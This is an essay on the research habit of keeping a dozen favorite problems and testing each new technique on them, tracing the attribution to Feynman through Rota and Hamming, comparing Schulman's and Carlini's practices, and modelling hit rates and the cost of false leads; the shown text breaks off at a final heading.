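# Keeping a list of favorite problems and trying each new technique on them

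## What the advice says and where it comes from

Keeping a list of favorite problems is a method for deciding what to work on in research. A researcher picks about a dozen unsolved problems, keeps them in mind for years while mostly working on other things, and tries each new technique on every one. People usually attribute the method to Richard Feynman (1918–1988), the American physicist who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, gave similar advice in a 1986 talk.

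The familiar wording comes from *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught* by Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher at MIT. In a single paragraph under the heading "Use the Feynman Method", Rota wrote that Richard Feynman was fond of telling people how to be a genius. They should keep a dozen favorite problems constantly in mind, though the problems would mostly lie dormant. Whenever they heard or read of a new trick or result, they should test it against each of the twelve to see whether it helped. "Every once in a while there will be a hit," and other people will put it down to genius. Rota gave no example, named none of Feynman's problems, and did not mention when or to whom Feynman had said this.

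The paragraph makes several demands. The list should have about twelve problems, a number for which Rota offered no reason. The reason may be that the researcher has to keep the problems in mind, which rules out a list of two hundred, while a list of one or two would give a new technique very little to help with. The problems are favorites, so the researcher chooses them by liking them. This is practical, since few people will remember the details of a problem for ten years out of duty, but it does not ensure that the problems matter to anyone else. The problems also lie dormant most of the time. The researcher need not work on them, only know them well enough to recognize when something new could help.

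The advice is demanding because it calls for trying each new technique on every problem. Someone with twelve problems who meets five new techniques in a week must run sixty trials, which is practical only if most take a minute or two. Nearly all the trials will fail, but the person looks like a genius because onlookers see only the one that worked.

### How good the attribution to Feynman is

Rota gave the talk at MIT in April 1996, at a conference in his honor, eight years after Feynman's death. A newsletter for young mathematicians put the text online that August, and the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed it in January 1997. Rota (1997) also included it in his book *Indiscrete Thoughts*. All three versions are the same text, so they count as one source. Rota opened by joking about his own reliability, saying that for years he had been publishing recollections "with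 a straight face and an occasional embellishment of reality", and promised the audience something different that day.

Nevai (1997), a prominent early critic of some of Rota's lessons, accepted the Feynman method. In *Three Lessons I Wish I Had Never Been Taught by Gian-Carlo Rota*, a half-serious letter to the *Notices*, Nevai attacked Rota's advice to publish the same result several times, stop worrying about mistakes and give lavish acknowledgments, but thanked him for the other seven lessons, including this one. Nevai did not discuss whether Feynman ever gave the advice.

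Rota had told nearly the same story in 1985, while Feynman was still alive, without mentioning him in it. He said in print that all the creative mathematicians and physicists he knew carried a dozen pet problems in their minds and automatically tested whatever they heard against them. As in the later version, people marvel that someone knew the right trick for Problem Three, unaware that he has been testing everything against it for years. Feynman was praised elsewhere in that conversation for his late move into computing, but Rota did not connect him with the habit. Feynman may have been one of the physicists Rota had in mind, or the observation may have been Rota's own and, over eleven years of retelling, he came to credit it to someone more quotable. Either way, the earlier version weakens the attribution to Feynman and slightly strengthens the case for the habit, since Rota was describing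 what he took to be common practice among his colleagues.

If Feynman was fond of giving this advice, other people should have heard it, but no second listener's account seems to have surfaced, and no statement by Feynman himself. He had a good opportunity to mention it in an interview with the astronomer Fred Hoyle, broadcast by Yorkshire Television (1973). He told Hoyle that he had often tried to notice what condition he was in when good ideas came, hoping for a formula, and had never found a correlation with anything. He was talking about states of mind at the moment of insight, so the remark does not contradict Rota, but it is a little surprising if Feynman had a favorite method to recommend.

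The record does contain other kinds of lists. In the American Institute of Physics oral history *Interview of Richard Feynman by Charles Weiner* (1973), Feynman went through a notebook from the summer of 1965, when he was teaching himself the physics of the strong interaction, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Near the front he had listed tasks in a loose order, which he did not feel bound to finish: summarize the known collision data, judge how far to trust a classification of particles known as SU(3), and understand a student's calculation of the mass difference between the neutron and the proton. These tasks were for the coming weeks and all within one field, and he started on them at once. *Reading Notes*, drawing on James Gleick's biography, describes an earlier notebook, titled "Notebook Of Things I Don't Know About", from when Feynman was preparing for a graduate examination.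 It covered physics that he didn't know but other people already did.

The lists of "Feynman's twelve problems" that circulate online are later reconstructions. Forte Labs, a company that teaches personal note-taking, offers twelve questions that Feynman "might have been referring to". Two of these are weak guesses. One asks for the principle that unites light, radio, magnetism and electricity, which James Clerk Maxwell had supplied in the nineteenth century. The other asks what caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which happened in 1986, two years before Feynman died, so the question could hardly have lain dormant for long. Art of Manliness' *Think Like Feynman*, however, relies on Rota's paragraph to state as fact that Feynman always kept a running list in his head and that this was the reason for his success.

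### What a trial involves

For example, suppose someone's list includes the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corner squares have been removed. The 31 dominoes must cover the remaining 62 squares, with each domino lying on two neighboring squares. Every attempt fails, but there are far too many arrangements to check by hand, so the owner of the list puts the puzzle aside.

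Months later she hears a lecture about a puzzle with five cups. The cups start upside down, and each move turns over any two of them. All five can never be upright at once, because each move changes the number of upright cups by two or leaves it the same. The number starts at zero, so it is always even, and five is odd.

She starts her trial by removing the cups, which leaves a general recipe: find a number that the permitted steps can change only in a restricted way, then show that the goal would require a forbidden value. Next she checks that the domino puzzle fits the recipe, and it does, since laying a domino is a step and a full board is the goal. She then looks for the number. Counting covered squares doesn't help, because each domino covers two and 62 is even. Then she thinks of the colors. Each domino covers one black square and one white, so at every stage she has covered equally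 many of each. But opposite corners of a chessboard share a color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. This is a hit, and it may have taken her ten minutes from hearing the lecture to finishing the proof.

The same recipe helps less with her other problems. If her list includes the question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, the trial ends almost immediately, because nothing in that problem corresponds to a step or a goal. If it includes covering a board that is missing one black and one white square, the recipe applies but gives no answer. Equal numbers of black and white squares remain, and this kind of argument can rule out a covering but can't produce one.

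Research problems are messier, and trying a technique on one may take an evening or a month. Feynman described an actual trial to the American Institute of Physics. In the summer of 1968 he was trying to work out what happens when two protons collide at very high energy. He pictured each proton as a collection of smaller constituents, which he named partons, but he was struggling because both colliding objects were complicated. When he visited the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, physicists showed him new measurements of electrons scattering off protons. The data followed a regularity, now known as scaling, that their absent colleague James Bjorken had predicted, though they could not explain his reasoning. Electrons have no known inner structure, so only one of the colliding objects was complicated. At two in the morning, in his motel, Feynman worked out that partons would produce the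 regularity. The measurements also settled whether a proton should contain many slow partons, a question in his theory that had worried him.

Here Feynman tried a new result on a problem he already had in mind, and overnight the benefit went both ways. He had been working on the problem every morning that summer, though, so it was not dormant, which is surely part of why the trial went so fast.

### Few problems, few tricks

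Rota argued in the same talk, two lessons before the Feynman method, that every mathematician has only a few tricks. An older number theorist had once disparaged Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, by claiming that all his work reused a few tricks. This annoyed Rota, who countered that the same is true of the very best mathematicians. He had carefully read David Hilbert's papers on invariant theory and found that Hilbert's proofs of deep theorems also reused a few tricks.

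Rota did not link the two lessons, but both habits produce many pairings of a problem with a technique while keeping one side fixed. Someone using the Feynman method keeps the same problems and tries new techniques on them, while a mathematician with a few strong tricks tries those tricks on whatever problem comes up. In both cases, the person knows the fixed side extremely well.

Feynman's best-known account of why he looked clever fits Rota's other lesson, the one about tricks, better than it fits the twelve problems. In his memoir, he explained that he had a reputation for solving integrals because he had learned an unusual method from a book in high school. "My box of tools was different from everybody else's," Forte Labs quotes him as writing, and colleagues had already tried all of theirs before they brought him the problem. Forte Labs cites this in support of the twelve problems, but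 it describes Feynman using one tool for years on other people's problems.

### Goals fixed early, timing left to new ideas

The machine learning researcher John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes two ways of deciding what to work on next, and the distinction shows what is unusual about a standing list of problems. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020), which he wrote in 2017 for participants in an OpenAI training program, calls them idea-driven and goal-driven research. In idea-driven research, a researcher follows part of the literature, reads a paper that shows how to do X, thinks of a way to do X better, and starts a project to test it. In goal-driven research, a researcher picks a new capability to achieve and solves the problems that stand in the way, testing existing methods before developing new ones. The goal has to be narrower than the aim of the whole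 subfield, and closer to making X work for the first time than to making it work better.

Schulman recommends goal-driven research to most people. Researchers read the same papers and have similar ideas, so someone who follows the literature risks pursuing an idea that another group has already worked out. A goal of one's own leads to questions that others are not asking. He adds that the two approaches overlap, because any improvement on a paper also serves the goals of its subfield.

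He does not discuss Feynman's advice, and a standing list mixes the two styles more thoroughly than that remark requires. The researcher begins as a goal-driven one would, by choosing specific things to achieve. A goal-driven researcher would then look for methods, while the owner of a list leaves the problems alone and reads. As in idea-driven research, work starts in response to a paper, but the reader asks whether the paper's method would help with any of twelve other problems, rather than how to do the paper's own task better. If the method would help, the reader starts a project whose goal may be ten years old and whose method is new to that problem.

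This arrangement should keep some of the protection that Schulman values. Thousands of people may read the same paper, but few will try its technique on the same problem. The protection is weaker if the list consists of famous problems, since many others in the field will try the technique on those too.

Leaving a problem dormant until a new technique appears also has a drawback. Schulman thinks that new algorithms and insights come from concentrating on a problem for a long time, and his own experience supports this. As a doctoral student he set out to make a robot tie knots in rope and ran into an unexpected subproblem about planning the robot's movements. His solution became the most influential product of the project, and he would not have had to invent it if he had left the knot-tying problem dormant. Waiting makes most sense when there is nothing left to try. Feynman told Yorkshire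 Television that physicists are stuck on a problem when they have tried all the known methods and none of them works, so whatever does succeed will look very different from what came before.

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes finding out what goals a system has, training it to have the right ones, and limiting the damage if the training fails. An alignment researcher's list of favorite problems might include how to tell whether a model's explanation of its answer matches the process that produced the answer. The researcher could then try a new method for reading the activity inside a neural network on that problem.

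## What researchers report about their own lists

Most of the evidence for keeping a list comes from successful researchers describing how they and their colleagues work. The best-known account is from a talk Richard Hamming gave to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research in March 1986. Hamming had managed the computers at Los Alamos at the end of the Second World War, then spent thirty years at Bell Labs, where he did pioneering work on error-correcting codes. He said the talk grew out of his envy of Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, whom he had seen up close at Los Alamos. He wanted to know why they were so different from him, so he read biographies and asked scientists how they had come to do what they did.

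### Ten to twenty important problems

In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) said that most great scientists have between 10 and 20 important problems "for which they are looking for an attack", meaning a reasonable way to start. When a new idea bears on one of these problems, he said, they drop everything else to pursue it. He added that this often comes to nothing, but a few successes are enough to do great science.

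Hamming's number is close to Rota's dozen. Rota's talk crediting Feynman came ten years after Hamming's, but Rota had already described the habit in print in 1985, as something common among the mathematicians and physicists he knew. Neither man mentioned the other, so these are probably two separate observations. But Hamming named no scientist who kept such a list, gave none of the problems, and did not claim to keep a list himself. He seems to have relied on remarks he overheard, and scientists make that kind of remark only when a new technique looks promising for one of their problems, so he had to infer the rest of the list and all the failed trials.

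Hamming used the word "important" in an unusual sense. Physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Hamming said these problems were not important because nobody had an attack on them. Taken strictly, this rule would empty the list, since the problems on it are still waiting for an attack. In *You and your research*, a later article that reused the talk's title, Hamming said more carefully that the list holds problems that might be important if the scientist had a decent attack, but this would let time travel qualify. In the book chapter he made from the talk, he treated importance as a matter of degree, saying that physicists seldom work on those three problems because they have so few clues about how to start. The sensible reading is that a problem belongs on the list if a usable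 clue might turn up during the owner's career. The owner has to guess this in advance, and Hamming offered little guidance on how to do so.

Hamming set aside time to think about which problems mattered. From lunch on Fridays, he would discuss only "great thoughts", such as what role computers would have in AT&T or how they would change science. He kept this up for years and estimated that it took 10% of his time. He had noticed that scientists did nine in ten experiments in the laboratory and the rest on a computer, and he told the company's vice presidents that the proportions would reverse. He said they thought he was crazy, but that he turned out to be right. These afternoons would help someone decide what to put on a list, but Hamming did not describe using them to try new techniques on old problems.

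Hamming observed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on. Those with open doors were interrupted, but sometimes picked up clues. He admitted that he could not prove cause and effect, since a closed door might just be a sign of a closed mind. In the later article, he connected this with the list, writing that people behind closed doors are less likely to hear the missing piece of one of their problems. If he was right, a list is of little use to someone who rarely meets new ideas.

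Hamming told a story, which he said he could not vouch for, to show how researchers can miss a discovery by being slow. He had remarked to a friend from Los Alamos that it was lucky the experiment revealing nuclear fission took place in Europe when it did, because it got the United States working on the atomic bomb. The friend replied that physicists at Berkeley had already gathered data that would have shown fission, but had put off analyzing it while they built more equipment.

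Berkeley did come close to discovering fission, but Luis Alvarez, who was there, remembered it differently. In recollections published by the American Institute of Physics, he described reading about fission in a newspaper during a haircut and running to the laboratory to tell his student Philip Abelson. Abelson had been working hard to identify what uranium produces when neutrons hit it, and Alvarez thought Abelson would have discovered fission within a few weeks. This account conflicts with the story of a neglected pile of data, unless Hamming's friend had another experiment in mind. Abelson was also looking for elements heavier than uranium, so fission was not a problem already on his list. The story supports following up results quickly, but it provides little evidence about keeping a list.

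### Favorites, and one problem at a time

Feynman, as Rota describes him, chooses problems he likes. Hamming says great scientists choose important problems, but he also believed that first-class work required emotional commitment to the problem. His ideal list would therefore contain important problems that its owner also cares about, and it may be hard to find twenty of them.

In the same talk, Hamming said that someone with a really important problem should let nothing else take the center of their attention. He believed that creative ideas come from the subconscious, which will work on the problem overnight if nothing else occupies it. This advice is difficult to combine with a list, because a researcher following it would not check each new result against nineteen other problems. The two fit together if they apply at different times, so that a researcher keeps many problems in mind until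 an attack appears and only one afterwards. Hamming's remark about dropping everything else suggests this. He did not explain what happens when a clue to another problem arrives during the year of concentration.

Hamming was also suspicious of reading for answers. One very smart colleague at Bell Labs was always in the library and could supply references on anything. Hamming predicted that no effect would ever be named after him, because people who constantly read what others have done come to think as they did. He said researchers should read mainly to find out what the problems are, and should think a problem through before looking at anyone's solution. Rota's method depends on a steady supply of other people's tricks, but this perhaps doesn't conflict much with Hamming's advice, since a trick from a different area is rarely a ready-made answer to the problem on the list.

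Hamming's advice to change fields about every seven years is harder to reconcile with keeping a list for decades. He thought people used up their ideas in one area, and he stopped reading papers on error-correcting codes to force himself out of the field. Anyone who did the same would miss the new techniques most likely to help with their older problems.

The nearest thing to a hit in Hamming's own work began with a technique. At Los Alamos, he thought about Buffon's needle, the classic puzzle of how likely a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines is to cross one of them. He decided that the needle didn't have to be straight, and that the lines didn't have to be straight or evenly spaced. Years later, metallurgists at Bell Labs asked him how to measure the amount of boundary between the crystal grains in a photograph of metal. He told them to lay a random line of fixed length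 on the picture and count the crossings. Because he already had the mathematics and other people brought the problem, this is closer to Rota's lesson about having a few tricks than to the lesson about a dozen problems.

In a 1995 lecture, Hamming described how he prepared for such moments. He had noticed that his colleague John Tukey could recall almost any useful fact when it was needed, while Hamming saw its relevance only after Tukey mentioned it. He began looking at each new piece of information from different angles until he had connected it with many others. Trying a new technique on a list of problems is one way to do this, since it connects the technique to things the researcher already knows well.

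### Schulman's running robot

Schulman also draws on his own career when he argues for choosing a specific goal over following the literature. In the second half of his doctorate, he wanted a simulated robot to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error guided by a reward. He settled on policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the robot's controller in whatever direction seems to increase the reward. He chose them because they could be analyzed mathematically and suited his skill in optimization.

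As Schulman's first results came in, DeepMind presented a program that had learned to play Atari video games using Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. Many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning on Atari games. Schulman had already explored it for his robot and concluded that it was a poor approach, so he continued with policy gradients. The robot learned to run, and the work produced trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and later proximal policy optimization (PPO), two training methods he counts among his best-known work.

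Schulman's example supports the claim that a goal of one's own gives a researcher a different viewpoint and some protection from being scooped. It also shows that a failed trial can be useful, because knowing that Q-learning, the fashionable technique, did not suit his problem kept him out of a crowded area. But he learned this by exploring Q-learning properly for a single goal, and someone who spends only a couple of minutes trying each technique on a list of problems would have less reason to be confident in the result.

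He adds that a goal helps people persist through a long project because they can imagine the finished result. It also lets a team divide up the work, whereas following ideas from the literature suits one or two people. But he warns against taking a goal too literally. There is usually some uninteresting way to get a particular robot to run, so he kept his algorithm free of special knowledge about the robot, hoping others could use it elsewhere.

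The strongest objection to list-keeping in Schulman's essay is his advice on switching. In his experience, researchers more often switch problems too frequently than too rarely. In machine learning, it is hard to know whether an idea has had a fair trial, because one wrong detail can make a good idea appear not to work. A quick trial will therefore miss some techniques that would have worked. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and drop a long, difficult project for a promising new idea, only to get disappointing first results. Schulman would pursue the new idea if it is quick to try and the possible gain is large. But he thinks researchers looking back over several months should find that they spent most of their time on projects that produced something, such as a paper.

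Hamming saw the opposite danger, persisting without results, which he thought was quite common. He gave the example of Albert Einstein, who spent most of his later life looking for a unified theory of physics. Hamming and Schulman may both be right, since Einstein's search took decades and Schulman is talking about months. Still, the advice to drop everything for a hit looks riskier after reading Schulman, particularly for a student with three unfinished papers.

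Every week or two, Schulman reviews his daily research notebook and sometimes moves items to a separate list of ideas and projects he has set aside. He does not report how often he returns to the list or whether it has led to anything. He also suggests spending perhaps one day a week on something totally different from the main project, and compares this to a rule that makes a learning program occasionally try a random action instead of the one currently rated best. He had not tried this himself when he wrote the essay, so the suggestion is not based on his own experience.

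### Carlini's file of ideas

Nicholas Carlini studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail. His *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024) reproduces the file he kept from March 2016 to the end of 2019, with a comment on what became of each entry. He writes an idea down when he thinks it could make a good paper, then goes back to what he was doing. A few times a year, when he has finished his current projects, he skims the last few entries and picks whichever still appeals to him most, or something new if none does.

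He estimated that he carried out about one idea in five and got nearly ten papers out of the file. Its roughly 64 entries support this estimate. In his comments, he connects about 16 of them to a paper or to his doctoral thesis, with several entries leading to the same paper. In about ten more cases, other researchers later did something similar or better. He tried a handful without success. He never started, lost interest in, or can no longer understand most of the rest, including one that stops mid-sentence.

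The comments also show how often he misjudged an idea. One early entry is about whether someone could plant a backdoor in a neural network, so that it misclassifies certain chosen inputs but otherwise works normally. Carlini considered working on this in the summer of 2017 but decided it probably wasn't interesting. Another group published the idea that year under the name BadNets, and he now thinks it would have been a great project. He also built a defense that withstood attacks better than the best one at the time, but never published it because he didn't think it was good enough. Keeping the ideas did not help him much in these cases, because he remembered them and still turned them down.

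He wrote down at least two ideas twice, and says that in one case he had apparently not noticed the first entry. Both ideas eventually led to papers. He had stayed interested in them without keeping the entries in mind, whereas Rota's method requires researchers to have their problems in mind when a new technique comes along.

Carlini opens his file of project ideas when he has time for a new project, while the owner of a standing list of problems starts work when a technique fits one of them. Many of his entries are specific tasks, such as breaking a particular published defense, which go out of date once somebody else does them or the defense stops mattering. A broader problem, such as how to tell whether an attacker has tampered with a model, could outlast dozens of these tasks. The file can also grow without limit because he doesn't have to remember it. Carlini did move somewhat toward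 a list of problems. He tried to write down solutions in the early entries, but later decided it was better to record which problems were worth solving.

He believes old ideas can become good ones because new techniques make possible what would have been insane five years earlier, which is also the reason for keeping a standing list. But since he usually skims only the latest entries, he may not reconsider the oldest ones often. He adds that the system suits someone who works on a few projects at a time in a young field full of untried ideas, and may not suit others.

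Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, comes closer to describing the Feynman method. He estimates that half his papers came from a spontaneous conversation, or from reading about a useful tool while he happened to be thinking about some problem, and he counts this as luck. One example is his work on membership inference, the task of determining whether a model's training data included a particular item. He liked the question when he first saw it, but stayed away from the field because he thought the existing methods made no sense. Later, another paper gave him an idea for a sensible method, and he developed his own attack before reading what others had done.

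This is the clearest success in any of these accounts, since the problem lay dormant until a paper supplied the missing idea. Carlini tells the story twice in the essay to support quite different advice, first to read all the literature and then to ignore it. The two versions are compatible, because he needed the literature to persuade the field and not to find the method.

Carlini is more willing than Schulman to abandon projects. He probably starts five times as many papers as he finishes, and begins with the part most likely to fail so that he learns early if it does. Before doing the research he often writes the best conclusion he could hope for, and drops the project if the conclusion only repeats the results. He also drops projects that are working but will not matter much. He would even leave a paper that is 90% finished for one that seems a hundred times more important, because he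 thinks a few papers have far more impact than the rest. Much as Schulman does, he warns that it is remarkably hard to judge a paper's impact before finishing it, and that a new problem always sounds more exciting than one that is several months old.

Carlini's example of a good switch is GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. He recalls dropping whatever he was doing to study it when it came out, but says he should have moved harder and earlier. The first mention of GPT-2 in his file follows a conversation at a conference that December. In the next entry he proposes extracting training data from the model, an idea that led to one of his most important papers. He may have started on GPT-2 earlier without noting it in the file, but the dates suggest he changed direction more slowly than he remembers. Hamming's memories can't be checked this way because there is no such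 file for him.

### Asking only the successful

People who had done first-class work told Hamming that it was worth the effort, but he had never dared to ask those who had not, and he called this "a biased sample". He was talking only about whether the effort was worthwhile, but the same objection, known as survivorship bias, applies to his description of the list, which he also based on great scientists. Scientists who did not succeed might have kept such lists too.

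Suppose a laboratory has 100 scientists, five of them great, and four of those five keep a list of problems. If 76 of the other 95 also keep one, the proportion is 80% in both groups, and keeping a list doesn't help predict who will succeed. If only 19 of the 95 keep one, lists are four times as common among the great scientists. Hamming's account is consistent with either case. Even the second case would not show that the lists helped, since people who know their field very well will tend to know 10 or 20 of its important problems anyway.

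Hamming asked less famous colleagues, at the chemistry table at Bell Labs, different questions: what the important problems in their field were, which of them they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. After that he had to eat elsewhere. Months later one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer but had not changed his research. McCall soon became head of his department and later a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. Hamming took this as support for his advice, but McCall's promotion came within a couple of months, so it more likely reflected work he had already done.

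The later accounts are not fully independent of Hamming's either, so their agreement with him may partly reflect his influence. Schulman recommends the 1986 talk to his readers, and Carlini repeats its question about why people are not working on the most important problem in their field.

Carlini's file is better evidence because it includes the ideas that failed. But he is a successful researcher, and nobody can say how many of his papers he would have written without the file. Researchers whose lists never led to a success have little reason to publish a similar record, and none seems to have done so. Testimony can show that busy people manage to keep lists and that a new technique sometimes solves a dormant problem. To find out whether list-keepers do better, someone would have to ask a few hundred doctoral students which problems they keep in mind and compare their careers twenty years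 later.

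## How often a list should produce a hit

None of these researchers counted their trials, so we can't tell from their accounts how often a list should produce a hit. A simple model can at least show what a given hit rate would require. Suppose someone keeps N problems and meets M new techniques a year. A problem and a technique match if the technique would move the problem forward, whether or not anyone notices. If every pair has the same probability p of matching, there will be N × M × p matches a year on average.

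Someone who tries 200 techniques a year on each of 12 problems makes 2,400 trials a year. If the chance of a match on each trial, p, is one in 2,000, they can expect 1.2 matches a year. These numbers are illustrative, and p is little more than a guess. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one match in a year is about 70%. Someone who kept only one of the problems could expect 0.1 matches a year, or one a decade.

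Keeping a list doesn't shorten the wait for any particular problem. Each of the twelve still takes ten years on average to get a match, but the owner is happy to make progress on any of them. Hamming joked that one of the chief tricks is to live a long time, and over a thirty-year career these numbers give 36 matches on average.

### How realistic the numbers are

Researchers seem to come across new work at about this rate. In a survey reported in *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019), they said they read almost 20 articles a month, or roughly 240 a year. About 600 people answered, all from memory, and two-thirds of them were engineers or social scientists. Many articles contain no new technique, so 200 may be high for someone who only reads, though talks and conversations make up some of the difference.

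The closest thing to a measurement of p comes from InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' unsolved research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) studied 166 of these problems, most of which the firms had first tried to solve themselves. On average, 240 people examined each problem and 10 submitted a solution. The firms gave 75 awards for 49 solved problems, or one award for every 530 examinations.

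An examination differs from a trial because each person chose the problem and brought everything they knew to it. The rate per trial would be about one in 2,100 if each person tried four techniques, or one in 21,000 if they tried forty. Industrial problems with a deadline are also probably easier than those people keep on a list for ten years. So one in 2,000 is possible, but it looks optimistic for a list of hard problems.

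The same data do support the idea that solutions often come from existing techniques. Of the roughly 40 winners who answered a survey, 72.5% said they had built at least partly on earlier solutions, their own or other people's.

### The cost of false leads

So far we have assumed that the owner recognizes every match, which is unrealistic if each check lasts a minute. Suppose the check catches 60% of real matches and wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs. The owner then gets about 0.72 hits a year, or one every 17 months, along with 48 false leads, so only one flagged pair in 68 is a real match. If it takes a day to find out that a lead is false, the false leads take 48 working days a year, nearly ten times as long as the 40 hours of checks.

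A day may be too little time to test a lead. Lakhani and colleagues found that people who submitted losing solutions on InnoCentive had spent an average of 36 hours on them, compared with 74 hours for winners. At 36 hours each, 48 false leads would take up most of a working year. A list is therefore practical only for someone who drops bad leads quickly, but this risks dropping good ones too, since Schulman warns that one wrong detail can make a good idea appear to fail.

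These costs determine whether a thirteenth problem is worth adding. Let s be the share of real matches that the check catches and f the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags. Let c be the time a check takes and d the time a false lead takes. Finally, let V be the value of a hit, in working time, after subtracting the work needed to develop it. A new problem adds M trials a year, so it is worth adding if

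M × p × s × V > M × [c + (1 − p) × f × d].

M cancels, so the answer does not depend on how much the owner reads. With the numbers above, each trial takes an average of 10.6 minutes, with one minute for the check and 9.6 for false leads. The left side is 0.0003 × V, so a hit must be worth at least 74 working days, or about three and a half months, beyond the work of developing it.

That threshold changes a lot with the assumptions, as the table shows. Because all the problems are alike here, a hit must be worth at least the number of days spent per hit.

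| Change to the example | Hits a year | Days on checks and false leads | Days per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 53 | 74 |
| Each false lead takes 36 hours | 0.72 | 221 | 307 |
| p is one in 20,000 | 0.07 | 53 | 736 |
| Check flags 0.5% of false pairs, catches 40% of matches | 0.48 | 17 | 35 |
| One-hour second look at every flagged pair | 0.65 | 23 | 36 |

If p is ten times lower, each hit takes about three years of work. The InnoCentive figures fit either value of p, so the model can't show whether keeping a list is worthwhile. It more clearly supports a stricter check, which loses a third of the hits but halves the work per hit, so an owner who is unsure about a pair should usually skip it.

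A second look does nearly as well and keeps more of the hits. The last row assumes that an hour's thought eliminates three in four false leads and keeps nine in ten real matches. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described something similar in his own work, comparing an inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam (quoted in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation).

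### Which problems, and how many

N does not appear in the condition either, so the model gives no reason to prefer a list of twelve. If all problems were equally good, the owner should keep either none or as many as time allows. In practice, people list their best problems first, so each later one has a lower p or V.

Each problem takes about 4.4 days a year in checks and false leads. If a hit takes 120 days to develop, that adds an average of 7.2 days a year per problem. At this rate, about 20 problems would fill a working year of 240 days. Hamming's range also ends at 20, but the inputs here are so rough that the agreement is a coincidence. Memory may limit the list to fewer problems.

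The choice of problems depends on p multiplied by V. Hamming's exclusion of time travel fits this, since no prize is large enough to make up for a p of zero. But a long shot can take little time to keep on the list. Most techniques are so plainly irrelevant to whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two that the problem produces hardly any false leads. If it produces none and p is one in two million, the problem is still worth a minute per technique, provided a hit is worth 29 years of ordinary work. Some number theorists would value a hit that highly.

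Vague problems are a worse use of time. For example, almost any result in neuroscience seems slightly relevant to how the brain works. If the quick check wrongly flags 10% of pairs for such a problem, with p still at one in 2,000, a hit has to justify 340 working days of effort.

### When there are too many combinations to try

Weitzman (1998) argued in *Recombinant Growth* that whole economies may face the same bottleneck. He modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the better plant varieties a research station gets by crossing existing ones. Each successful idea can be combined with others in turn, so the number of possible combinations grows explosively. The eventual limit on growth is therefore the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

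*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives the example of an economy that starts with 100 ideas. They form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of these work, the economy gains 49 ideas. Adding those creates 6,076 new pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. If testing a pair costs a million dollars, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year. After a few more rounds there are 153 million untested pairs, so from then on the budget determines how many ideas succeed.

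*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) models a research budget R divided equally among H new combinations. Each combination succeeds with probability π(R/H), which rises with spending, but never at an increasing rate. The expected number of successes is H × π(R/H). As H grows, π(R/H) approaches k × R/H, where k is the gain in probability per unit of spending when spending is near zero. H then cancels, so the expected number of successes approaches k × R, which doesn't depend on the number of combinations.

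For a standing list, R is the time its owner has for trials and H is the number of problem-technique pairs. Once time is the constraint, adding problems or reading more papers produces almost no extra hits. In Weitzman's model it does no harm either, because the first bit of spending on a combination is at least as productive as any later bit. That pattern of returns seems wrong for research. It takes a while to recall a problem and see what a technique does, so six ten-second checks are probably worth much less than a single one-minute check. An overlong list could therefore produce fewer hits than a short one.

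Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it disappointing that the number of combinations plays almost no formal part in Weitzman's growth rate. In Jones's alternative, combinations vary in quality and only the best one matters. On a list of problems, this would make hits rarer as a problem ages. If a technique helps only when it beats everything the owner has tried before, and new techniques are no better on average than old ones, then after K trials the chance that the next technique sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. At 200 techniques a year, that chance falls to one in 2,000 after ten years and one in 6,000 after thirty.

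On that view, p declines and the list's owner should retire some problems. Keeping them makes sense only if new techniques are better than old ones, or at least different in kind. That is plausible in a young field such as machine learning, but less so in one where the methods have barely changed in decades.

### Related problems and rival readers

The 70% chance of a match is based on the false assumption that pairs are independent. A technique that fits one problem may well fit two others like it. If matches always came in threes, the average would still be 1.2 a year, but the chance of getting any in a year would drop to 33%. A list of twelve versions of the same problem will therefore go through long periods without a match. Papers also repeat techniques, and if 200 papers contain only 50 distinct ones, the expected number of matches falls to 0.3 a year.

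Some pairings of problem and technique are also much more likely to succeed than others. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, another analysis of the 166 InnoCentive problems, found that solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Lakhani and colleagues describe a firm with a puzzling result that leading toxicologists could not explain. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field.

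Selection may be part of the explanation. Firms had usually tried the obvious methods before posting a problem, and people probably enter a contest outside their field only when they see a good fit. The owner of a standing list has likewise already tried the standard methods on each problem, so techniques from other fields should have a higher p, although they also take longer to understand.

Rivals reduce the value of a list of famous problems. Suppose three other people try the same technique on the same problem, each as fast as the owner and as likely to notice a match. The owner's chance of noticing it first drops from 60% to 24%. The owner then gets 0.29 hits a year, and each hit takes about 180 working days because the false leads take as much time as before. An obscure problem avoids most of this competition, but a hit on it may be worth less.

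### One goal, or none

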